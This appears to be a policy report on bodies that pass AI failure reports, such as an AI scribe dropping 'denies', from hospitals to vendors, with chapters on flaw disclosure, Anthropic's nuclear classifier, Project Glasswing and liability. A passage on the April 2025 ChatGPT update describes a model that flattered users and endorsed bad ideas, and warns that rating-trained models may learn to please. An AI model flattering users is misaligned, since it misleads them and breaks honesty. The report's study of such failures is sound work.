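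In Brazil, managers of hydroelectric dams could use these forecasts to decide how much water to keep in a reservoir. If they keep the level high and heavy rain comes, the reservoir floods nearby property. If they keep it low and little rain falls, they have to buy expensive replacement supplies. Suppose a flood costs $10 million and replacement supplies cost $6 million (both figures are invented). With no forecast, dry, normal and wet seasons each have a one-in-three chance, so a high level costs $3.3 million on average and a low level costs $2 million, and the managers should keep the water low. If the institute forecasts a 50% chance of a dry season and a 20% chance of a wet one, a high level costs $2 million on average and a low level costs $3 million, so they should keep it high.

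To use the forecasts this way, the institute and the managers had to negotiate how to connect the institute's climate model to the managers' reservoir model. The managers could take part because they already had a model, and users without one would have found the forecasts much harder to apply. The institute's pilot projects advanced where the forecasts were good, the need was clear and local support already existed. Guston described the institute in 1999, when its applications division was only months old, so his account is better evidence of how users began to change the forecasts than of any lasting benefit.

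The United States has also paid for regional teams that work repeatedly with the same communities. One NOAA programme funds university teams to help people adapt to droughts, floods, fires and rising seas. The University of Washington's Climate Impacts Group has worked with tribes and rural communities in the Northwest. Its *CIG Update* reported that a team was installing indoor and outdoor air sensors at a tribal facility and developing a real-time dashboard of heat and smoke there. Unlike a research article, such a dashboard can help someone decide that day whether to close windows or move an event indoors.

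Sea Grant, a federal coastal programme, trained Maine residents to measure changes in the shoreline. Guston and colleagues say this produced more data and made the public more confident in it. Nurses who helped collect examples of scribe errors might likewise trust the resulting test more than one from a vendor.

A single funder can end these services. NOAA terminated the Northwest team's grant in May 2025. The grant had paid for a quarter of the Climate Impacts Group's work, and *CIG Update* (2025) reports that the group eliminated two jobs and scaled back others. NOTUS's *Trump Cuts Funding to Two Centers That Help Prepare Communities* found that a second centre had lost its funding and that eleven still had theirs. Many of the remaining centres declined to comment for fear of losing their funding too. NOAA's *Climate Program Office FY 2026* (2026) invited applications for a new round of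 regional grants, but new money cannot immediately replace staff who have left or the trust they had built.

A separate federal network had similar trouble. Its northeastern centre, NE CASC (2026), announced that it would end all activities when its agreement expired at the end of August 2026. The new agreement it was waiting for would have funded 16 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, as well as staff who support its partnerships.

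Besides cutting a programme's money, a funder can restrict its work. When Sea Grant's national office changed its education priorities, the programme in Hawaii had to stop teaching schoolteachers about climate change, regardless of what the teachers wanted. By contrast, no single government can close the IPCC by withdrawing a grant, but its budget depends on so many governments agreeing that it can nearly run out of money while they argue.

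### Miller's case against two fixed sides

Clark Miller of Iowa State University, another contributor to the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, argues that the two sides a boundary organization is supposed to connect are not fixed beforehand. Miller studied the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, a committee established by the UN climate convention in 1992. Its members are government representatives with relevant expertise, and officially they advise the convention's governments on science. In practice, they mostly behaved like a legislative subcommittee, asking other experts for advice, judging how useful it was and occasionally setting up new expert groups.

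Much of their work concerned what Miller calls hybrids, which combine facts and values. One example is a country's inventory of greenhouse gas emissions, for which governments have to decide what to count and how to count it. Both decisions involve technical knowledge and political judgement. Fox and colleagues found that the error rate of an AI scribe depends on how strictly the auditors define an error, so it is a hybrid too.

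Miller describes several ways in which the committee managed hybrids. Each has a counterpart for AI scribes:

- **Building them.** The committee helped experts and officials negotiate common ways to measure emissions. Nurses and engineers would need to negotiate a common definition of a serious error.
- **Taking them apart.** Members questioned scientific claims and exposed the assumptions behind them. A nurse might point out that a vendor's accuracy score treats every word as equally important.
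- **Deciding who decides.** The committee assigned some questions to scientists and others to political bodies. A hospital and a vendor would have to settle whether clinicians or engineers determine that a fault is fixed.
- **Making them credible to different audiences.** Countries could choose their own methods for counting emissions, but had to compare them with a standard one. Hospitals could do the same with their error counts.

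The two-sided picture needs three corrections. First, neither side is uniform. IPCC delegates come from weather agencies as well as foreign ministries, and a vendor's safety engineer may agree with a nurse more than with the vendor's own sales staff. Second, the line between technical and clinical questions is a result of boundary work, so an institution cannot take it as given. Third, Miller objects that theories of boundary organizations make these bodies look weak by emphasising their dependence on both sides. A body that defines what counts as a serious scribe error would have considerable power over both hospitals and vendors.

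Charles Powers of Rutgers University, commenting at the same workshop, rejected the view that facts are socially constructed and said it was not good enough for a farmer. He has a point, because a recording can settle whether a patient denied having chest pain. But Miller's argument does not depend on doubting such facts. People still have to choose which errors to count and how much each matters. A more serious limitation is that Miller's list of tasks does not establish whom the body should answer to. Guston's requirement that the body be accountable to both sides still helps with that, provided its designers ask who within each side gets a say.

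### Two global assessments of AI

Two international groups now assess the evidence on AI. One produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a series that began after a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second with the journalist Maria Ressa.

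| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Volunteer scientists | More than 30 writers | The panel's 40 members |
| Who reviews | Experts and governments | Outside experts, country nominees, companies and civil society groups | Members, with wider consultation planned |
| Who controls the final text | Governments, for the summary | The writers and chair | The panel |
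| How often | Every several years | About once a year | Once a year, plus briefs on particular topics |

Neither AI group needs governments to approve its wording, so both can work faster than the IPCC. The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

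The drawback of their independence is that no government has committed itself to the findings. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers for the International AI Safety Report, but the advisers gave only technical feedback. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The US opposition matters because American companies develop many of the leading models, so the US government is best placed to press developers to act on the panel's findings.

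Frontline practitioners have no direct way to send failure reports to either group. Bengio and colleagues invited comments from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from about 30 civil society groups. None of these is a hospital, utility or newsroom. The writers synthesise existing evidence, so a nurse's report would probably reach them only after a researcher had studied the problem and published the results. They have also narrowed their scope to risks from the most advanced AI, so a routine error in a medical note is less likely to be covered.

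The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers a wider range of subjects, including health. In one example, which the panel took from a research paper, machine translation in Tigrinya turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an error that any nurse who spoke the language would notice. The panel also cites public databases of AI incidents, a second indirect route. Yet its call for regular dialogue about AI includes developers, governments and scientists but leaves out the organizations that use AI in their work. The omission is odd because the panel also says that evaluators should test the whole system in use, including its users and surroundings.

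The panel could gather failure reports without changing its mandate, which allows it to publish briefs on particular topics. For a brief on AI in hospitals, it could invite bodies such as ECRI to submit verified, anonymized reports, then rate the evidence as IPCC authors do.

### Which model suits which task

Broad synthesis suits questions that many governments share and that change slowly, such as whether AI scribes as a class need regulation. It is too slow for telling a vendor that its scribe has been leaving out words such as "not" since last month's update. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would become about 26 to 300 times as long over the roughly 33 months between the IPCC's choice of authors and the planned publication of its next major report.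 Scribe errors may not change at the same rate, but an assessment on the IPCC's timetable would mostly describe products that no longer exist.

A climate service is a better model than the IPCC for a hospital and its AI vendor. The staff of a similar service for AI would work with the same wards for years, learn which errors matter there and deliver results in a form the vendor can use, as the forecasters did for the dam managers. Such services should also come before any IPCC-style assessment, because the IPCC could draw on a large body of published climate research, whereas most failures of workplace AI have probably never been written down. A few such services could supply the evidence for an annual assessment if they used the same definitions and recorded product versions.

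They could also adopt two IPCC practices with little effort. The IPCC rates evidence and agreement separately, and it publishes every review comment with a response. A vendor could then challenge a finding in public, and a hospital could judge whether the objection was sound. Line-by-line approval is worth the effort only when a finding will have no effect unless every party accepts it. A dropped "denies" doesn't need that approval, because one vendor can correct it without waiting for the others to agree.

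## Getting a developer to act on a finding

A vendor that can correct a fault still has to decide that it is worth correcting. Suppose a boundary organization tells a scribe vendor that its product drops 4% of dictated negatives, and includes test cases that show it. Someone at the vendor has to open the report, rank it against other work, find the cause, try a fix and check that it helped. The report can stall at any of these steps.

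### From the inbox to the engineers

A large developer may have a customer support desk, a security team and several teams that work on how the model behaves. Security teams tend to have the clearest procedures for outside reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, promises prompt evaluation of potential vulnerabilities that are reported responsibly. But a "denies" missing from a hospital's notes is not a security vulnerability, so a security team may close the report or forward it without making anyone responsible for it. Support staff may treat it as one customer's complaint and advise the hospital to proofread its notes.

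If the report reaches a product team, someone ranks it by how severe the fault is, how many users it affects, how hard it is to fix and who is complaining. Suppose an AI scribe writes 500,000 notes a month, and misplaces a heading in 25,000 of them and omits a drug allergy in 50. The headings will attract far more complaints and are easier to fix, but a missing allergy can kill someone. Software security has widely used severity scores to help with such choices, but no equivalent for errors in medical notes is as widely accepted. A boundary organization can help by having clinicians grade the severity before it sends the report, so an engineer doesn't have to guess.

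### What a developer can change, and how quickly

Once engineers know the cause, they usually have several possible repairs. The times in this table are rough and differ between companies.

| What changes | Example for dropped negatives | Time needed | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to users | Warn clinicians to check negatives | Hours | Tired staff forget the warning |
| System instructions | Tell the model to keep every negative | Hours to days | The model adds denials that the patient never made |
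| Filters | Have a second model compare the note with the transcript | Days to weeks | False alarms teach clinicians to ignore it |
| The product | Highlight each negative and link it to the recording | Weeks | Checking takes so long that doctors turn it off |
| Later training | Reward the model for notes that keep negatives | Weeks to months | The model gets worse at something else |
| Original training data | Add more clinical speech | Months, with the next model | The effect is too small to notice |

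Quick fixes, such as a warning and new instructions, don't change the underlying model. A vendor might reasonably start with them while it prepares a more lasting fix, but it may lose interest in that work once the complaints stop.

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first changed the system instructions to limit the damage, then went back to the previous version, which took about a day. Among other changes, the update made new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this weakened the part of training that had been holding flattery in check. Results from its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

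The episode shows why developers should be careful in how they use feedback from practitioners. A thumbs-down records that a nurse disliked a note but not why, and a model trained on many such ratings may learn to please nurses instead of recording what patients said. Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version was better, so it won't fix a scribe that has always dropped negatives. After any repair, the vendor should rerun its whole set of tests on the old and new versions, since the repair may introduce a fault unrelated to negatives.

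### Stuck between the vendor and the model's developer

Many scribe vendors build on a model that another company trained, and a report can pass between the two companies without the fault being fixed, even when everyone behaves fairly reasonably. Suppose the vendor tells the model's developer that the model drops negatives. The developer's engineers ask for an example. The vendor cannot send the recording because it contains patient data, and it does not want to reveal the instructions it gives the model because competitors could copy them. The engineers try a similar sentence without those instructions, get a correct answer and close the report. The vendor then tells the hospital that the fault lies in the model.

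A boundary organization could break the deadlock with an anonymized transcript and a second model. It would run the transcript many times through each model, both with the vendor's instructions and with plain ones. If both models fail only with the vendor's instructions, the instructions are probably at fault. If the original model fails with both sets of instructions and the second model fails with neither, the original model is probably at fault. If the only failures come from the original model with the vendor's instructions, both companies have something to investigate. The vendor would have to share its instructions in confidence, which it may be more willing to do with a neutral body than with its supplier.

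Even when the vendor finds a fix, other products built on the same model may still have the fault. The boundary organization should therefore send its report to both the vendor and the model's developer at once, and treat the vendor as responsible until the developer agrees in writing to take over.

### Voluntary disclosure

Software companies have about 30 years of experience with reports from outsiders, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). Their usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a vulnerability tells the vendor privately, gives it time to release a fix, commonly 90 days, and then publishes the details. The finder has no legal power over the vendor, but a vendor that ignores the report knows that customers and attackers will soon read about the problem.

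AI researchers were slow to adopt this practice. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes a "zero notification paradigm", in which people who discovered how to attack a machine learning algorithm tended to publish without warning its developers or users. Participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) thought AI vulnerabilities attracted so much attention that companies had strong incentives to keep quiet about them, and that some companies might even prefer not to look for them.

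*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposed extending the software practice to flaws in machine learning models. In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, and asked developers to accept reports on a wide range of problems and to promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. They also wanted a shared centre to pass each report to every affected company, because a flaw in one model often appears in others. Such a centre would be useful when both a scribe vendor and its model supplier need to know about a fault.

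FLARE-AI, a reporting tool, puts some of this into practice. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes how the tool's designers consulted model developers, including Anthropic and Google, as well as security coordinators and the AI Incident Database. The reporting form is available as a demonstration. Its value will depend on whether developers respond to the reports they receive, and helping to design the form does not commit them to respond.

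For failures like the scribe's, a boundary organization should depart from the software timetable by warning hospitals as soon as it has confirmed the fault, and use the 90-day deadline only for the repair. Secrecy protects users from attackers until a fix is ready, but a scribe can drop "denies" without any attack, and clinicians who know about the fault can watch for it. For a similar reason, one participant in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* thought users should know about inherent vulnerabilities in their systems.

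A hospital group could use hashes to show that it had documented an error by an AI scribe by a certain date, without identifying the product or the patient. When Anthropic finds a vulnerability in other people's software, it publishes a hash, which is a code computed from the details of the finding. Nobody can work back from the code to the details, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they produce the same code.

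### Joint work on a nuclear classifier

Solving some problems requires knowledge that a developer cannot get from a report. Anthropic wanted to detect users who sought help with nuclear weapons, but its staff could not reliably tell a dangerous question from a student's harmless one. Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, could. The two organizations began working together in 2024, and in August 2025 Anthropic announced that they had built a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear-related conversations into worrying and harmless ones.

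Much of the agency's knowledge is secret and Anthropic's conversations with users are private, so neither could simply share what it knew. The agency instead gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build the classifier. The two organizations tested it on artificial conversations, and in Anthropic's preliminary results it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The list served as a boundary object, since it expressed the agency's concerns without revealing secrets, in a form Anthropic could turn into software.

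Real conversations were harder to classify than artificial ones. After Anthropic began using the classifier, events in the Middle East prompted many people to ask about nuclear issues, and it wrongly flagged some of their conversations. Artificial conversations written beforehand could hardly have covered those events. Anthropic could recognise the wrongly flagged conversations as harmless by reviewing the flagged conversations together.

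Nurses and a scribe vendor could work in the same way. The nurses would list the phrases and situations in which a lost word is dangerous, and the vendor would build a filter from the list without seeing any patient's record. But the vendor would have less reason to take part than Anthropic did, because the NNSA has expertise that no company can hire on the open market, and the harm it wants to prevent would be a disaster for Anthropic too.

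### Legal permission to test

Sometimes the law prevents anyone from producing a finding. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse imagery, and a developer or charity could commit that crime by prompting an image model to see whether it will produce any. Testers had to rely on indirect checks, or wait for images that criminals had made with the model to appear online.

UK law now provides an exception, which the government announced in November 2025 as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers can authorise AI developers and child protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can generate this material. They can also authorise tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without a person's consent. Developers can then find and fix gaps in a model's safeguards before release.

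The permission does not oblige developers to have their models tested. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but argued that testing should be compulsory, since the companies least worried about the problem are presumably the least likely to invite testers. A person who attaches an illegal image to a report as evidence may also be committing another offence. FLARE-AI asks about such material in its first step and directs the reporter to the authorities instead of accepting it.

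Hospitals face a milder version of this obstacle if a vendor's terms of use forbid them to test the product or publish what they find. A hospital can ask for a contract that permits testing, so removing the obstacle doesn't require a new law.

### A legal duty to report

The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires operators of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment and in running electricity networks, to report serious incidents. An operator that identifies one must immediately inform the provider (the company that put the system on the market), and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must investigate and correct the problem. It must also report to the authorities itself, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

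These duties were to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The operators' duty now starts on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the act lists, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These developers still depend on vendors and operators to tell them what happened in a hospital or control room.

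The nurse's chest-pain note would probably fall outside the rules even after 2028. A scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk. A serious incident also has to cause real damage, such as death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights, and the nurse corrected the error before it caused any. The law will require operators to report some of the worst failures, but reporting near misses, which are much more common, will still be voluntary.

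### When reports arrive faster than repairs

All of these routes depend on someone having time to make the repairs. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, shows what can happen when no one does. It uses Anthropic's models to find vulnerabilities in software, including open-source programs. This reverses the usual roles, because the AI developer sends the reports and the programs' maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to act on them.

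Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. On November 2, 2026, they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside firms' check. By its count, maintainers had patched about 12% of the vulnerabilities it had reported, up from 6% (97 of 1,596) in May. But over the same period, the number of reported vulnerabilities without a patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

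The security company VulnCheck gives a more critical count. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings one by one, and found only 217 marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the corresponding number of vulnerabilities reported but not marked as fixed at 4,866.

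The ledger probably undercounts patches. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had compared the same two sources in September, when Anthropic's totals showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202. The totals therefore grew by 208 patches in two months, while the ledger grew by 15. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and withholds details until the disclosure period ends. Still, by either count, most reported vulnerabilities had no patch.

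The first bottleneck was at Anthropic, where reviewers have to reproduce each finding and judge its severity. In October the company said it had found more than 29,000 candidates but manually reviewed only about 6,000. It then introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own code and sort through the results themselves, which moves the checking to people who are already short of time. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate does not cover reports that skipped their review.

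Bulk reporting can work when the recipient has asked for it and has the staff to handle it. Earlier in 2026, while Anthropic was checking crashes that Claude had found in Firefox, a researcher at Mozilla, which makes the browser, encouraged Anthropic to send them all without validating each one. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Firefox 148 included fixes for most of the problems. Mozilla has professional engineers and had discussed the process with Anthropic beforehand, which is not true of every project that receives reports from Glasswing.

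SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has since set aside $35 million in credits for its models to support organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their projects. The credits may help people write patches faster, but maintainers still have to decide whether each patch is safe to accept.

A boundary organization that collected failure reports from a hundred hospitals could overwhelm a small scribe vendor in the same way. It should merge reports of the same fault, send the most dangerous faults first and agree with the vendor on how many it can handle. It should also judge itself by the number of faults that remain open, because counting reports sent would reward it for adding to the backlog.

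### Why developers decline

Developers often have legitimate reasons for not acting on a finding, one of which is that they already know about the problem. Garrity counted about 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, and VulnCheck found cases where a patch appeared before Anthropic had reported the vulnerability. Closing a duplicate report of a software bug loses little information, but even the twentieth report of an AI failure such as a dropped negative helps to show how common the fault is and which wards it affects. The vendor should therefore attach it to the first report instead of discarding it.

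Engineers may also be unable to reproduce the failure. One correct rerun proves little, so the sender should report how many attempts they made and how many produced the failure.

A third reason is that the fault is real but too rare, or too far from the product's intended use, for the developer to fix. Anthropic's totals include some confirmed bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code can't normally be reached or the attack is outside the project's "threat model", the set of attacks it is meant to withstand. Anthropic itself gave a similar answer in February 2026, when it declined to fix a flaw that outside researchers had found in Claude's desktop extensions, which connect the model to other programs on a user's computer. It said the flaw fell outside its threat model. A scribe vendor could likewise reply that its product does not support a particular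 dialect, which is fair only if the vendor told the clinic before it bought the scribe.

A developer's refusal to act on a finding is hardest to judge when the fix involves a trade-off. A scribe that records every negative will produce longer notes, and doctors may skim them and miss something else. A stricter nuclear classifier would catch more dangerous conversations but also block more physics students. The scribe's vendor may be right not to change it, but clinicians should have a say in a trade-off whose harms fall on them and their patients. A boundary organization can ask the vendor for a written reason and publish it, so that hospitals can adjust how they use the product or buy another. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the stated reason is the real one, although an embedded evaluator, working inside the developer with agreed access, might be able to.

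### What gives a developer a reason to act

Publicity works quickly on failures that are easy to understand. Users widely shared examples of ChatGPT's flattery online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A missing word in a confidential medical note is unlikely to get that attention. Regulators can act on less visible failures, and under the EU's AI Act they will be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties on high-risk systems. But a regulator's remit may not cover the product, and in the United States it doesn't cover many documentation tools.

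Liability gives a vendor a more general incentive, but only if the vendor pays. Suppose a fault leads to two successful lawsuits a year at $500,000 each. A vendor that bears those costs should be willing to spend up to $1 million a year to fix it. If the vendor's contract passes the costs to hospitals and doctors, the repair saves the vendor no legal costs, though it may keep some customers from leaving.

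Contracts often shield developers from liability. In an Alabama case about a patient's death, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). Medical Economics (2025) notes that vendor contracts can shift liability long before a dispute reaches court. The opinion article *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (KevinMD, 2026) argues that disclaiming all responsibility was acceptable when software only scheduled appointments, but is not when it writes a suicide risk assessment.

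The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, took up the issue in October 2026 with a framework that gives physicians, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the argument that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover the other's legal costs and damages. A vendor can use such a clause to make a hospital or doctor pay for an error that only the vendor could have prevented.

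In November the AMA called for laws to put the framework into effect. The laws would protect physicians who used a product as intended, and require AI companies to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harm from tools they require doctors to use. The AMA represents physicians, who would gain most from this protection, and legislators have not yet adopted the proposal. But the principle of placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm is sound, and it would give vendors a financial reason to read failure reports.

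Liability can also discourage the honesty those reports depend on. A vendor that logged a hundred reports of dropped negatives may look worse in court than one that never asked for reports. Courts and legislators could reduce this problem by counting prompt, documented repairs in a vendor's favour and treating a failure to look for faults as negligence.

Hospitals can put incentives for developers into their contracts without waiting for new laws. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from an insurer of nurses, advises buyers to take advantage of a buyer's market by bargaining for information that helps them monitor the tool, indemnification by the developer, adequate developer insurance, and a promise that disclaimers in the terms of use will not apply. A hospital could also set a deadline for the developer to answer failure reports, and make renewal depend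 on the scribe's score in a held-out test.

A small practice is unlikely to win such terms alone. Liability experts also worry that practices are adopting AI tools faster than they understand what they are agreeing to (Physicians Practice, 2026). A boundary organization could write standard clauses and have its members refuse to buy without them. A vendor that could ignore one clinic's complaint about a missing "denies" would then risk losing the business of several hundred clinics.

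## Governing a body that answers to both sides

If a body can turn several hundred clinics away from a vendor, both the vendor and the clinics will want a say in how it uses that power. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which funds and reviews research on air pollution, has faced this problem since 1980. Its founding sponsors were the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry, which the agency regulates.

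### How the Health Effects Institute works

In the late 1970s, the EPA and carmakers were in conflict over emissions limits and the science behind them, including the first studies of carbon monoxide. In the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, Terry Keating of the EPA explains that in 1977 Congress required the agency to ban any new vehicle or part that it found to threaten public health. Congress also required carmakers to prove that their products posed no such threat. Carmakers therefore had to produce a great deal of evidence, but the agency doubted that it could trust research from the industry.

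Charles Powers, then an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran the EPA's office for vehicle pollution, persuaded leaders on both sides to support an independent institute. Each side contributed about $3 million a year. The original agreement did not provide for increases, so the budget stayed near $6 million for two decades. US consumer prices roughly doubled in that time, so by the end the money paid for about half as much research.

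The first board had members whom neither side could easily dismiss as partisan. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired it, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs were members. The sponsors approve appointments to the board, which then acts independently. It appoints the institute's committees and manages its staff. A study goes through these steps:

1. The research committee and staff ask the sponsors what they need to know.
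2. The committee and staff design projects and invite applications. They and outside reviewers assess the proposals, and the board approves the choice of researchers.
3. The institute signs a contract with the researchers that sets out the work, then audits its quality while it is under way.
4. A separate review committee commissions outside reviews of the draft report and writes its own critique, which covers both the quality of the science and what it implies for regulation.
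5. The institute publishes the critique together with the researchers' report.

The second committee is useful because people who chose a study and worked on it for years will probably want it to succeed. Publishing both documents also prevents the reviewers from suppressing a study they dislike and the researchers from hiding the criticism. A body for AI scribes could copy this by having one group of nurses and engineers choose which failures to test and another group review the results.

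In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute and found its research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. In the terms Cash and colleagues later used, the work was credible but not salient enough. One possible reason is that the arrangements that prevented sponsors from interfering in the science also insulated the scientists from the sponsors' deadlines.

The academy recommended that the institute develop a strategic plan, vary its research agenda more, improve its relationship with its sponsors and look for new sponsors outside the car industry. It also advised the institute to relax its insistence on balanced funding. Under strict balance, neither side can give more than the other is willing to, so a $3 million limit from carmakers would also limit the EPA to $3 million.

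The institute then expanded its board, took on new sponsors, studied pollution from sources other than vehicles and began to reanalyse other researchers' data. Keating lists these changes but does not measure whether later studies reached regulators any sooner. The account is also fairly friendly, since Keating worked for one of the sponsors and Powers, the institute's co-founder, co-wrote the workshop report.

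### Reanalysing the disputed studies

The institute's best-known reanalysis covered two studies of fine particles, tiny specks of soot and other matter that people breathe deep into their lungs. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 adults and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. A study of American Cancer Society data on more than 500,000 adults also linked fine particles to higher death rates. The EPA relied on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

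Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality and did not want to hand the data to their opponents. They instead gave access to HEI, which chose a new team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked samples of the data against the original records, repeated the calculations and then analysed the data in many other ways. In 2000 it reported almost the same results as the original researchers. It also found things they had not, such as a stronger link between pollution and death among people with less education.

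A boundary organization could likewise examine a hospital's recording and a vendor's instructions without passing either to the other side.

The political dispute continued after the reanalysis. In January 2021 the EPA issued a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data were not public, and a court struck it down within weeks. The institute survived, and by the mid-2020s it still drew its core funding in roughly equal shares from the EPA and the worldwide vehicle industry. Other sponsors paid for separate programmes, including one on oil and gas production. The institute had also become known outside the United States for its reports on global air quality. But about half its core budget depends on a federal agency whose priorities can change with each president.

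### Five powers

A body accountable to both sides needs more than equal funding. Its charter also has to settle who appoints and dismisses its leaders, who sets its agenda, who can see which data, who can stop publication and who hears appeals. The table shows a suggested allocation of these powers for a body that connects hospitals with scribe vendors.

| Power | Hospitals and practitioners | Vendors and model developers | What neither should be able to do |
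|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing | Choose their own board members and jointly approve the director | The same | Dismiss the director alone, or because of a finding |
| Setting the agenda | Nominate failures and rate their severity | Nominate topics and say what evidence engineers can use | Strike a topic from the list |
| Seeing data | Open their incident records and see results for products they use | Open version histories and instructions, and see enough to reproduce a fault | Choose which relevant records investigators see |
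| Publishing | Correct errors and remove patients' details | Correct errors and ask to remove trade secrets | Block a conclusion or delay it indefinitely |
| Appeal | Challenge a finding or a refusal to investigate | Challenge a finding or a demand for data | Choose the person who decides |

The power to dismiss probably matters more than the power to appoint, because a sponsor can dismiss someone after seeing a finding it dislikes. County extension committees can only recommend a dismissal. A fixed term and a requirement that both sides agree to a dismissal would make retaliation harder. A sponsor could still retaliate by withdrawing its money, so the charter should require long notice of a withdrawal.

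The academy's criticism of HEI is a reason to give sponsors a real part in setting the agenda. Each should be able to ask for work it needs by a certain date, such as a test before a contract comes up for renewal. But both sides may avoid the same embarrassing subject, so the body could keep, say, a fifth of its budget for investigations that no sponsor requested.

A right to approve publication makes an evaluation less credible even if nobody uses it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. OpenAI may have asked for no changes, but readers couldn't know that. The condition therefore made a favourable finding less convincing, which wasn't in OpenAI's interest either.

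Both sides should be able to appeal. A vendor may have good evidence that investigators tested an old version of its scribe, and a nurse may have good reason to object when the body declines to investigate a report. Someone both sides accept should decide each appeal within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. An appeal should not suspend publication until everyone is satisfied, because a vendor could then keep appealing until it had replaced the product.

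### Who speaks for the domain

The table puts "hospitals and practitioners" in one column, but they often want different things. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) show how much their goals can differ. They used focus groups, industry and news sources, and workshop comments to compile an inventory of the AI tools that nurses encounter at work, then examined three in depth, for scheduling shifts, monitoring patients and writing charts.

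The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines real nurses' experiences. She asked not to work the night shift but has to, because no one she could find on staff could override the AI scheduling system. During the shift, she uses at least eight kinds of AI and spends much of the time correcting their output. An older patient throws a shoe at a screen showing an "AI nurse" after the system fails to understand the patient's accent.

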